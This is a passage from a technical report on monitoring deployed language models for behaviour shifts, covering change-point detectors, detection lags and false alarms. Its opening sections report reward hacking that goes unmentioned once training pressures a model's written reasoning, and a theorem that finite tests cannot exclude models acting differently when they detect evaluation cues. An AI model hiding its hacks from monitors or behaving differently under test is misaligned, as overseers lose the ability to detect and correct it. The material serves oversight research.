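A model's behaviour can also change how much evidence it leaves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google analysed the run to estimate how training affected this reasoning. The analysis concerned reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training without doing the task as intended.

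During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

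If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from 89 to about 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. An operator who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, and one who counted acknowledged hacks would have concluded that it had fallen by about 10%, even though the estimated total rose.

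The difficulty is that a score based on the reasoning measures a product:

rate of mentioned cases = rate of the behaviour × share of cases that the model mentions

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 2% of its replies and mentions it in 90% of those cases. If it later takes shortcuts in 6% of its replies but mentions them in only 30% of those cases, the rate of mentioned shortcuts is 1.8% both times. A score based on mentioned shortcuts would therefore stay the same even though shortcuts had tripled. A change in the judge that scores the replies can also hide a real shift in behaviour or make one appear where there is none.

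Google's evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. The change happened in training, so it would reach users with a new version, which is when an operator most needs to compare behaviour before and after. Between updates, the share of mentioned cases may be fairly steady, although the context could affect it. More broadly, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

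The remedy is a second score that does not depend on the model's written reasoning. Google's analysis used features of the solutions for this purpose. For code, an operator can check whether a program solves the problem or merely detects the test cases. Agreement with false claims is even easier to check because it appears in the reply, so the judge need not read the reasoning. The problem is greatest for behaviour that is hard to recognise without knowing what the model was trying to do.

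### Situations outside the log

A log is finite, so it leaves out most of the situations a model could meet. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about what this means for safety tests. The theorem concerns policies, which assign a probability to every action given the history of the interaction and any cues the model can observe.

The theorem has three premises:

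- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of histories.
- The possible policies include some that respond to cues associated with evaluation, such as the standard wording of test prompts.
- At least two policies behave identically in all the observed histories but differently in others.

No test confined to those histories can therefore distinguish the two policies. The probability of any observed history depends on the evaluator's messages, the cues and the model's responses to them. If two policies respond identically throughout the test, they give every possible test record the same probability, so no rule for reading the record can tell them apart better than chance. Repeating the same tests would not help, because the two policies are not identifiable from these histories however much data is collected. A model that passes has shown only that it has one of the policies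 that behave well under test, and some of those policies may behave badly elsewhere.

The theorem follows almost entirely from its third premise. If two policies agree on everything the evaluator can observe, observation can't separate them, even if the models ignore every cue. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether training produces models whose behaviour differs outside the test. The cues give a reason to expect this, since a model that responds to signs of evaluation would behave differently in just the situations that the evaluator doesn't see. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional, and does not conclude that tests are useless or that good behaviour in a test implies deception. If the possible policies were simple enough, for instance because they could not use context, behaviour in the test might determine behaviour elsewhere.

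Santos-Grueiro also bounds how much behaviour can differ between testing and real use. If the two settings are equally likely and the model can tell them apart only by its cues, the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the information the cues contain about the setting, in nats. Cues that fully revealed the setting would contain 0.69 nats. The bound is loose, since a gap of four percentage points, as between 2% and 6%, requires only about 0.0008 nats. A model would have that much if its cues let it guess the setting correctly 52% of the time. Removing the obvious signs of a test may therefore leave enough information for a gap of that size, although the bound does not imply that any model would use it.

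Claiming that a model's behaviour has shifted on logged traffic is much narrower than claiming that the model is safe everywhere. Suppose the model agreed with false claims in 2% of its logged replies last week and 6% this week, on the same mix of requests. The theorem's third premise, that behaviour coincides on the observed histories, then fails for this comparison, so the theorem does not apply. An operator can detect the change without knowing how the model would act on other traffic or why it acts as it does.

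The theorem does apply when the operator draws conclusions about behaviour outside the log. For example, the ChatGPT logs in which OpenAI's researchers measured misbehaviour left out business accounts and API traffic. A model that could recognise those settings might behave differently there, and no amount of data from other users would reveal it. A log also can't rule out a policy that behaves differently only after some event that has not yet happened.

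The source of the baseline also matters. An operator might measure a rate of 2% in tests before launch and 6% in live traffic afterwards. The difference could reflect a shift, or the model could always have behaved differently in tests than in real use. Comparing live traffic with earlier live traffic avoids this ambiguity, but leaves the operator without a baseline on launch day.

In live traffic, a change in cues can also look like a shift in the model's state. Suppose a model agrees with false claims in 2% of its replies when the system prompt mentions that the company reviews conversations, and in 6% when it does not. If the operator deletes that mention, the rate triples even though the model's disposition in each situation is the same. This is another case of the traffic-mix problem, and the operator can address it by comparing replies given under the same system prompt. But the operator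 can stratify only by cues it knows about and records, and the model may be responding to others.

The table sets out the assumptions under which the log identifies each quantity.

| What the operator wants to know | Assumptions that make it identifiable | What can break them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rate of flags on logged traffic has changed | The log covers the same part of the service throughout | Gaps or changes in logging |
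| Whether the rate of the behaviour has changed | The judge's error rates are known or stay the same | A new judge, or a new style of reply that misleads it |
| Whether the model's disposition has shifted | As above, and each narrow kind of request appears before and after, under the same system prompt and tools | A kind of request that disappears, a changing mix within a kind, or a cue that nobody recorded |
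| Whether an update caused the change | Random assignment of users to the old and new versions | Only one version in service |
| How much of the time the model is in the shifted state | One yes-or-no score is enough if both rates are known | Rates taken from a different model or period |
| The rates in both states as well | Two states, with either persistence and three consecutive scores, or three independent scores per reply | Topics that persist, or one judge's errors affecting all the scores |
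| How often the model does something that only its reasoning reveals | The model mentions a constant share of cases | Training that changes what the model writes |
| How the model behaves outside the logged traffic | An assumption that links behaviour there to behaviour in the log | Cues that let the model tell the two apart |

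## How long detection takes

Even when an operator can distinguish two hidden states given enough data, a model that has shifted from one to the other keeps answering users while the data accumulate. The time to detection depends on how much evidence each log entry provides and how many false alarms the operator will accept.

The change point is the first log entry after a shift. The detection lag is the number of entries, or the time, from the change point to the alarm. The average run length is the mean number of entries before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Raising a detector's alarm threshold lengthens both. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose mean rises slightly after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the detector raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have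 shortened the lag but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

Even with an average run length of 100,000, a false alarm can come much sooner. The wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so there is a 1% chance of one in the first 1,000 normal replies and a 63% chance in the first 100,000.

### How a CUSUM works

The CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running sum of log likelihood ratios and never lets it fall below zero:

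new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + log likelihood ratio of the new score)

In the running example with an error-free judge, a reply that agrees with a false claim adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the sum, and any other reply subtracts 0.042. While the model is normal, these changes average −0.019 per reply, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a shift they average +0.027, and the sum climbs until it crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 7.2, seven agreeing replies in a row would raise the alarm, as would eight with 35 other replies scattered among them.

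The reset at zero keeps a long quiet period from delaying the response to a later shift, as the prediction step of a filter does.

The operator has good reason to update the sum after every reply. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that a CUSUM updated item by item detects a changed proportion substantially faster than the traditional method, which groups items into batches and checks each batch separately. It is also faster than a CUSUM applied to the batch totals.

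### The classical bound

The average amount that a shifted reply adds to the log likelihood ratio is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no score with a rate of e₀ before the shift and e₁ after it, the divergence is

D = e₁ × ln(e₁/e₀) + (1 − e₁) × ln((1 − e₁)/(1 − e₀))

For rates of 2% and 6%, this is 0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267 nats per reply. A nat is the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural.

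Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, established how the divergence limits the lag. His criterion is the average lag in the worst case, where the shift comes at the least convenient moment, after the data that leave the detector least prepared for it. When the required average run length is very long, the smallest lag that any detector can achieve is approximately

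lag = ln(average run length) / D

Lorden proved that the CUSUM achieves this in the limit of very long run lengths. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the field, Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at every run length. Both results assume independent scores and known rates before and after the shift.

The logarithm comes from a property of likelihood ratios. If the model stays normal, the probability that the likelihood ratio for a shift ever reaches 100,000 is at most 1 in 100,000. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he analysed change detectors using one-sided hypothesis tests. A CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every reply and raises the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. If each test has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the first false alarm will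 come after at least 100,000 replies on average. The threshold on the logarithmic scale is therefore ln(100,000), or 11.5, and a sum that rises by 0.0267 per reply needs about 430 replies to reach it.

With the imperfect judge, which flags 6.5% of normal replies and 9.5% of shifted ones, the divergence falls to 0.0065 and the lag grows to about 1,760 replies. Rare behaviour takes much longer to detect. If a behaviour rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000 replies, the divergence is only 0.00013, even with an error-free judge. An average run length of 100,000 replies would be too short, since it would contain only about ten cases of the behaviour. With an average run length of ten million replies, the lag is about 124,000 replies.

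Detection can take fewer replies than calculated above. Tests that start at neighbouring replies share nearly all their data, so false alarms are rarer than assumed above. In the running example, a threshold of 11.5 gives an average run length of more than seven million. An operator who needs an average run length of only 100,000 can lower the threshold to about 7.2, which reduces the lag to about 245 replies. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives the more accurate formula, which subtracts a constant (about 5 here) from ln(average run length) before dividing by D.

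| | Error-free judge, 2% to 6% | Imperfect judge, 2% to 6% | Error-free judge, 1 to 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence per reply (nats) | 0.0267 | 0.0065 | 0.00013 |
| Average run length (replies) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Lag by the simple formula (replies) | 430 | 1,760 | 124,000 |
| The same lag at 50 replies a day | 9 days | 35 days | 6.8 years |
| At 1,000 replies a day | 10 hours | 42 hours | 4 months |
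| At 1 million replies a day | 37 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Lag with the lowest threshold that gives this run length (replies) | 245 | 820 | 45,000 |

For a single agent, even the shorter lag for the rare behaviour is two and a half years. The lag for this behaviour also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand, the divergence would fall by a factor of more than seven, and the simple formula would give a lag of about 940,000 replies.

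A busier service needs a longer average run length to keep false alarms rare. At a million replies a day, an average run length of 100,000 means ten false alarms a day. To have only one a year, the operator needs an average run length of 365 million. The detection lag grows with the logarithm of the average run length, so it rises only from 430 replies to about 740, or from 37 seconds to about a minute.

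The size of the shift matters far more. Halving it more than triples the number of replies needed to detect it. By the simple formula, a rise from 2% to 4% takes 1,450 replies to detect, and a rise from 2% to 3% takes 5,200.

### When the rates are uncertain

Operators rarely know in advance what the new rate will be. A CUSUM tuned for a rise to 6% still detects a rise to 4%, but takes roughly 20% longer than one tuned for 4%. Xie and colleagues describe an alternative, the generalised likelihood ratio, which tries every possible new rate and uses the one that best fits the recent data. It usually can't be updated from a single stored number, so in practice it uses only a limited window of recent data.

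The normal rate may also be unknown, for example just after a product launch. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) splits the log at every possible change point and tests whether the rate is higher after the split than before it. In simulations, this method performed comparably to a CUSUM that was given both rates. However, its threshold is higher than necessary when cases are rare. With a normal rate of 1%, a version designed for an average run length of 500 had an actual average of about 1,000.

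An operator who knows when an update went live can shorten the lag by starting the sum above zero at that moment. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM Control*, recommend starting halfway to the threshold. They report that the chemical company DuPont, which ran more than 100,000 CUSUMs daily, almost always did this. In the running example, if a shift arrives with the update, a halfway start cuts the lag from 245 replies to about 150. It also carries about a 2% chance of a false alarm soon after each harmless update. The benefit is brief because the sum soon returns to zero in normal operation.

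Correlation between consecutive scores can make false alarms more frequent. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, examined a detector tuned for a rise in the rate of cases from 1% to 2.5%. It ran for an average of about 29,200 observations before a false alarm when the observations were independent, but only 12,700 when consecutive ones had a correlation of 0.10. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer again but delays detection. Mousavi and Reynolds found it more efficient to compute each likelihood ratio from both the current score and the previous one. In their model with a correlation of 0.10, a case that follows an ordinary observation multiplies the odds of a shift by 2.5, but a case that follows another case multiplies them by only 1.12, because cases tend to cluster whether or not the rate has changed.

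### Gradual shifts

When a rate rises gradually, the first replies after the change point are almost the same as those before it, so they provide very little evidence. Liang and colleagues extend the classical bound to such changes. The detection lag is approximately the time the divergences of successive replies take to add up to ln(average run length).

Suppose the rate in the running example rises steadily from 2% to 6% over 100 days, at 1,000 replies a day. The divergences add up to 11.5 after about 21 days, when the rate has reached only 2.8%. Detecting a sudden jump to 6% would take ten hours by the same formula. The gradual shift does more harm before it is detected, even though it affects each reply less. Users receive about 88 more false agreements than normal in the 21 days, compared with 17 in the ten hours after a jump.

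This calculation assumes that the detector is designed with advance knowledge of how the rate will rise. It overstates the lag, just as the simple formula does for a jump. An ordinary CUSUM tuned for a jump to 6%, with its threshold at 7.2, would take roughly 16 days to detect the gradual rise and six hours to detect the jump.

A shift that fades may never be detected. Liang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if evidence keeps accumulating fast enough, and it fails if the divergence shrinks in proportion to the time since the change point.

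### An alarm based on the filter's probability

Unlike a CUSUM, Shiryaev's rule gives the probability that a shift has happened. It computes this probability with the two-state filter described earlier, modified to assume that the model never returns to normal on its own, and raises an alarm when the probability crosses a threshold. If a shift is equally likely to begin at any reply and the filter's assumptions are correct, an alarm at 99% will be false at most 1% of the time. Among all detectors with the same probability of a false alarm, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average lag.

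With shifts still beginning once in every 396,000 normal replies, the filter in the running example would need about 500 replies after a shift to reach 99%. Lowering the threshold to 50% would bring the alarm about 170 replies sooner, but as many as half of all alarms might be false.

Lorden's criterion uses the detection delay for a shift at the worst possible moment and needs no estimate of how often shifts occur. Shiryaev's criterion averages the delay over all possible moments, which requires an estimate that an operator with only one or two past incidents can't make well. An operator who overestimates the frequency of shifts will get more false alarms than the threshold suggests. In practice the two detectors behave much alike when shifts are rare. Xie and colleagues note that the CUSUM is also close to optimal by Shiryaev's criterion if the prior probability of a change at each step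 is small enough.

Xie proposes similar alarms for deployed language models, with a threshold set to limit false alarms while the system behaves normally. An alarm could trigger recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature. The damage from a shift therefore depends on both the detection lag and the time these responses take.

### Detecting a hallucination within a reply

These lags are far too long for a single session. In the running example, twenty shifted replies provide 0.53 nats on average, but the alarm requires about 7. Detection within a session requires a score that provides much more information per entry. For example, a drop in the success rate from 95% to 16%, the difference between the best and worst states fitted to Claude's reasoning answers, would provide about 2.1 nats per answer. With an average run length of 1,000 answers, the simple formula then gives a lag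 of between three and four answers, if someone can mark them.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied change detection on an even smaller scale, to the tokens of a single reply. The change point is the first token of a hallucination, a passage in which the model makes something up. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which people have marked hallucinations. Of the 2,700 texts in the test set, 943 contained at least one. About 0.4% of faithful tokens were followed by the start of a hallucination, and hallucinations lasted 11 tokens on average.

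The detectors could use 33 measurements for each token, including the probability the generating model gave it and signs of whether the text followed from its source. Itkin estimated that these measurements differed between faithful and hallucinated tokens by 3.5 nats. For an average run length of 100 tokens, the classical bound on detection delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

An ordinary CUSUM needs to know the probability of each combination of 33 measurements in both states, and nobody does. Itkin therefore trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, to estimate whether each token was hallucinated. The log odds of that estimate, minus a fixed reference value, replaced the log likelihood ratio in the sum. This learned CUSUM was the fastest detector at an average run length of 100 tokens, but none came near the bound:

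| Detector | Average lag when it caught the hallucination (tokens) | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Non-linear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm on its latest estimate | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, learned CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The lags in the table exclude hallucinations that a detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a lag lasting to the end of the text, the average lag rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The learned CUSUM also caught the smallest share of hallucinations, so it may be faster partly because it catches only the more obvious ones. The false-alarm limit was also generous, since texts have about 120 tokens and an average run length of 100 allows roughly one false alarm in every text without a hallucination.

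The learned CUSUM improves on the linear classifier, and Itkin attributes about two-thirds of the improvement to a better score for each token and about a quarter to adding up scores over time. The network's score used only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats in the measurements. With 0.78 nats, the formula gives a lag of 5.9 tokens instead of 1.3, but the observed lag is 11.5. Adjusting the formula for the strong correlation between consecutive scores gives about 126 tokens. Itkin concludes that neither version of the formula is accurate here, because both assume long waits, whereas the detector reacts before the correlation between scores has faded.

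Most of the 3.5 nats came from differences in how widely the measurements varied, while a CUSUM of this kind mainly responds to a change in their average. Adding a measurement of how far the text contradicted other replies to the same prompt provided new information but did not shorten the lag. An operator should therefore calculate the expected lag from the distribution of the score the detector uses, rather than from all the information in the log. The figures come from a single collection of texts, and Itkin notes that the 1.3-token bound is optimistic because it treats the measurements as independent.

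### Detecting a decline within a conversation

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect a decline over many turns. In a preliminary experiment, three models attempted 48 mathematics problems that arrived in pieces over four to nine turns. The models saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages. Keeping the model's earlier replies in the context lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that chance could explain.

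The main experiment used 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn gave the model new events and a question with an exact answer, so Şenol could measure accuracy at every turn. Şenol tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B in 30 conversations each. He adjusted the difficulty to each model and kept it constant in some conversations, so that harder questions could not explain a decline in accuracy in those conversations.

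With the full conversation in the context, the models answered about 60% of the questions correctly during the first five turns, but only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell in all three models, even when the questions stayed easy. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the conversation, accuracy after turn 20 was between 65% and 71%. The summary removed the models' earlier replies, shortened the context and corrected any errors, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

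A live monitor usually lacks the right answers, so Şenol also tested three measures that don't need them. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of the reasoning. Consistency is how often several answers to the same prompt agree, and stability is how similar their wording is. The table shows the averages for GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data for all three:

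| Measure | Turns 1 to 5 | Turns 81 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

An operator who watched only the last three measures would have seen little sign of trouble. Stability rose. Consistency increased between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved, and it fell slowly, long after most of the accuracy had gone. Şenol's explanation is that a model which has adopted a wrong figure can keep reasoning from it coherently and repeatedly. More data would not make these measures a reliable warning, because they do not move with accuracy.

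There was also no normal period from which to learn a baseline, because the decline began at the first turn even in the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour. Şenol therefore tested the detectors on the version with the correct summary, where accuracy changed mainly because the questions became harder or easier at scheduled turns. A CUSUM applied to accuracy, with rules fixed in advance, detected a change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. One reason it detected so few was that it averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34.

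A later version without this restriction detected 14 and 15 of the 18, but also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 Llama conversations that had no scheduled change. When it used coherence instead of accuracy, it detected only 5 and 8. Şenol designed this version after seeing the earlier results, so its results are weaker evidence than those of a test planned in advance.

A simple formula shows why even a perfect measure of accuracy struggles in a single conversation. Suppose a monitor averages the last W answers from each of m conversations and compares the result with a threshold. Let p₀ be the accuracy before a drop and p₁ the accuracy after it. If the monitor may give a false alarm 5% of the time and must detect the drop 80% of the time, the smallest drop it can detect is

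smallest drop = (1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √(m × W)

The numbers 1.64 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With an initial accuracy of 0.8 and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for eighteen. These figures apply to a single check. A monitor that checks after every turn needs a stricter threshold, and with 67 checks the smallest detectable drops rise to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09.

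Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors gave larger values. A monitor of one conversation detected 80% of drops within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by at least about 0.5, for instance from 0.8 to 0.3. Pooling six conversations reduced the required drop to 0.2, and pooling eighteen reduced it to 0.1. The scheduled changes in the experiment were between 0.1 and 0.3, so most were too small to detect in one conversation. When Şenol pooled real conversations in groups of six, the CUSUM detected all three types of scheduled change in both Llama and Gemma. Each model had only two groups for checking false alarms, and one of Gemma's produced an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is still very uncertain.

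Pooling works here because every conversation in a group changed at the same turn. If accuracy had dropped by 0.5 in only one of the six conversations, the pooled accuracy would have fallen by about 0.08, well below the 0.2 drop that the monitor needed. An operator can use pooling to learn that conversations tend to deteriorate after, say, turn 10, and then change the software to send a summary.

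All the tested models are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026, so the speed of their decline is a poor guide to current systems. Şenol excluded Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, because it answered even the hardest individual questions too accurately. He did not test it in the long conversations, so it is unknown whether its accuracy would have declined. The formula for the smallest detectable drop does not depend on the model, so if a stronger model declined less, the change would be even harder to detect in a single conversation.

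## False alarms and alarms about the wrong thing

An alarm can be wrong in two ways. The detector can cross its threshold by chance when nothing has changed, or a change in the judge, the users or a server can trigger the alarm when the model's disposition has not changed. An operator can make the first error as rare as it likes by raising the threshold, but real changes then take longer to detect. A higher threshold does not prevent the second error, because a lasting change in the judge keeps producing evidence until the alarm sounds.

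### Three ways to state a false-alarm rate

The simplest measure of false alarms is the error per look, the probability that a single check raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Control charts, which factories have used since the 1920s, typically raise an alarm when a measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its normal average. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* gives the probability of this as 0.0027 per look if the measurements follow a normal distribution. The average run length, which is the average number of looks until a false alarm, is then 1/0.0027, or about 370.

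For one metric checked once a day, that means about one false alarm a year. But an operator might track refusals, sycophancy and tool errors separately for each language, product and model version. With 500 metrics, the operator should expect 500 × 0.0027, or 1.35, false alarms a day. The table assumes that the metrics are independent.

| | One metric | 500 metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false alarm on a given day | 0.27% | 74% |
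| Average wait for the first false alarm | 370 days | 1.3 days |
| Probability of a false alarm within a year | 63% | almost 100% |
| Probability of a false alarm eventually | 100% | 100% |

Monitoring rare behaviour produces more false alarms than the normal distribution predicts, because counts of rare events are lopsided. In the running example, 100 replies contain two cases on average when the model behaves normally. The upper three-sigma limit is 6.2, so seven or more cases trigger an alarm. The probability of this is 0.4%, three times the normal distribution's probability of exceeding the upper limit.

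The last row of the table shows the difference between an average run length and a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that a detector with a finite average run length is certain to give a false alarm eventually if the model never changes. A longer average run length only delays that alarm. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm needs a detector whose average run length is infinite.

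Tracking fewer metrics would reduce the false alarms, but a pooled metric can hide a local problem. In Li's study of judges that change over time, one monitor tracked each topic separately. When the strong judge scored at least a fifth of the items, this monitor detected a mild decline in a single topic in about half or more of the runs. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the decline.

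A detector that accumulates evidence can cover many metrics with a fairly small increase in detection lag. With 500 metrics instead of one, each metric's average run length must be 500 times as long to keep the overall rate of false alarms the same. By the simple formula for the detection lag, this requires ln(500) ≈ 6.2 more nats of evidence, or about 230 more replies in the running example.

### How many alarms are real

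Suppose the operator with 500 metrics has two real shifts a year, and each raises an alarm on one metric. The three-sigma limits produce about 493 false alarms a year, so only 2 of 495 alarms, or 0.4%, are real. Even if each shift raised alarms on ten metrics, the share would be 4%. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms will probably start to ignore alarms.

Widening the limits to about 4.55 standard deviations would reduce the false alarms to one a year. If the operator still caught both shifts, two alarms in three would be real. With 1,000 replies a day and a perfect judge, the upper limit for the running example would rise from 3.3% to 4.0%. The measured daily rate would still exceed that limit on almost any day after a shift to 6%, but after a shift to 3% it would do so on only about 3% of days, down from 25%.

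In statistics, the expected share of alarms that are false is called the false discovery rate. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, consider it more useful than separate run lengths when an operator monitors many streams, such as one for each of 1,000 agents. If every agent gives 50 replies a day and has a detector with an average run length of 100,000 replies, the operator will get a false alarm every two days on average.

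Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when a filter's probability of a shift crosses a threshold. It also controls the false discovery rate, and Halme and Koivunen report that one threshold for all the streams is enough to do this. If the filter's assumptions are correct, a threshold of 95% means that at most 5% of the alarms will be false on average.

### Why a filter can be too confident

Halme and Koivunen warn that detectors that are optimal under a particular model can do much worse when the data depart from it even slightly. In interaction logs, the likely departures are correlated replies, regular cycles and emission probabilities that differ from those the model assumes.

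Correlation makes cases cluster, and a filter that assumes independence counts each case in a cluster as separate evidence. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated that, for the CUSUM tuned for a rise from 1% to 2.5%, a correlation of 0.05 cut the average run length from about 29,200 observations to 18,500. A CUSUM tuned for a rise to 4% was more vulnerable, and its average run length fell from about 29,100 to 10,000 at a correlation of 0.10. This is because a detector designed for large shifts responds to short bursts of cases, which clustering produces.

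A model's performance can rise and fall in regular cycles even when its weights stay the same. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no significant trend over the three months. But about 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages followed daily and weekly patterns, with a range of 0.139 between highest and lowest points. They suggest that providers may use ways of running a model that need less computation when their servers are busy, though they had no data from inside OpenAI to test this. The study covers only one problem and one model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

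A cycle in the normal rate can cause false alarms even if the operator has the right average. Suppose the normal rate in the running example is 2.5% for half of each week and 1.5% for the other half. The average is still 2%, but the CUSUM's average run length falls from 100,000 replies to about 30,000, because the high half of the week adds far more false alarms than the low half prevents.

A wrong emission probability has the same effect all week. If the operator assumes a normal rate of 2%, the average run length is about 15,000 replies when the true rate is 2.5% and about 4,000 when it is 3%. The operator can check for such errors by running the detector on several months of old logs and counting the alarms, although some of those alarms may be real shifts that nobody noticed.

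Without such a check, ordinary variation can look like change. *GardenBench* (2026) gave current models the same tasks every day and compared their accuracy in the second half of August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on August 17 but worse on August 23 and 26. *GardenBench* says such fluctuations suggest that models may improve or decline after deployment. But two unchanged models of similar accuracy would also swap places from day to day by chance, so the swaps alone are not evidence that either model changed.

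### Betting against "no change"

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that needs fewer assumptions than a filter. The operator only has to specify what "no change" means. In the running example, it could mean that the next reply has at most a 2% chance of being a case, whatever has happened before.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains the method as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each score before seeing it. The size of the bet can depend on all earlier scores, but if "no change" is true, the bet must not make money on average. For a score S_t of 0 or 1, the rule can be

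new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (S_t − 0.02))

where λ sets the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 50, so that wealth never becomes negative. With λ at 2.04, a case multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3 and any other reply multiplies it by 0.96. At a true rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959, or 1. These are the likelihood ratios used throughout the running example, so a likelihood ratio is one kind of e-process. An operator who does not know the shifted rate can choose λ from the earlier scores instead.

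If "no change" is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes using a gambler who starts with one unit of money and tries to win a casino's entire capital. Suppose gamblers start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. If more than one in 20 succeeded, their average wealth would exceed $1, which is impossible in a game that makes no money on average. An operator can therefore check the wealth after every reply and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

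In the running example, 100 replies with six cases turn $1 into $14.50, which is not enough for an alarm. Ten cases turn it into about $1,390. Over a limited period, the actual chance of a false alarm is usually below the bound, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026). One reason is that wealth often jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. An operator who can calculate this effect may use a lower threshold and detect shifts sooner.

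The method in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) assumes only that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the expected value of the next score, given all the earlier ones, stays constant. The scores need not be independent, but clustering can still make that expected value change. In Mousavi and Reynolds' model, with an overall rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.10, a case is followed by another case 10.9% of the time. A gambler who bet heavily after every case would therefore make money even though the AI model had not changed.

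One remedy is to place a single bet on each session, scored by the share of its replies that are cases. Clustering within a session then doesn't cause extra false alarms, as long as earlier sessions don't affect the expected share in the next one. If the rate follows a weekly cycle, the operator can define "no change" by the highest normal rate. If that rate is 2.5% instead of 2%, the simple formula gives a lag of about 630 replies for a shift to 6%, up from 430.

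### From e-processes to change points

A single e-process responds slowly to a late shift because the gambler loses money while the model behaves normally. A filter without a prediction step is slow for the same reason. If the model shifted after 1,000 normal replies, the gambler would need about 820 more replies to reach $20.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new $1 bet at every reply. The detector adds up the current value of all the bets:

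new total = (old total + 1) × multiplier for the new score

One dollar is put in per reply, so if nothing has changed, the expected total is never more than the expected number of replies. This holds even if the operator uses the scores to decide when to stop. If the operator stops when the total reaches 100,000, the expected number of replies is therefore at least 100,000. This proves the guarantee on the average run length without simulations or a long history of normal data.

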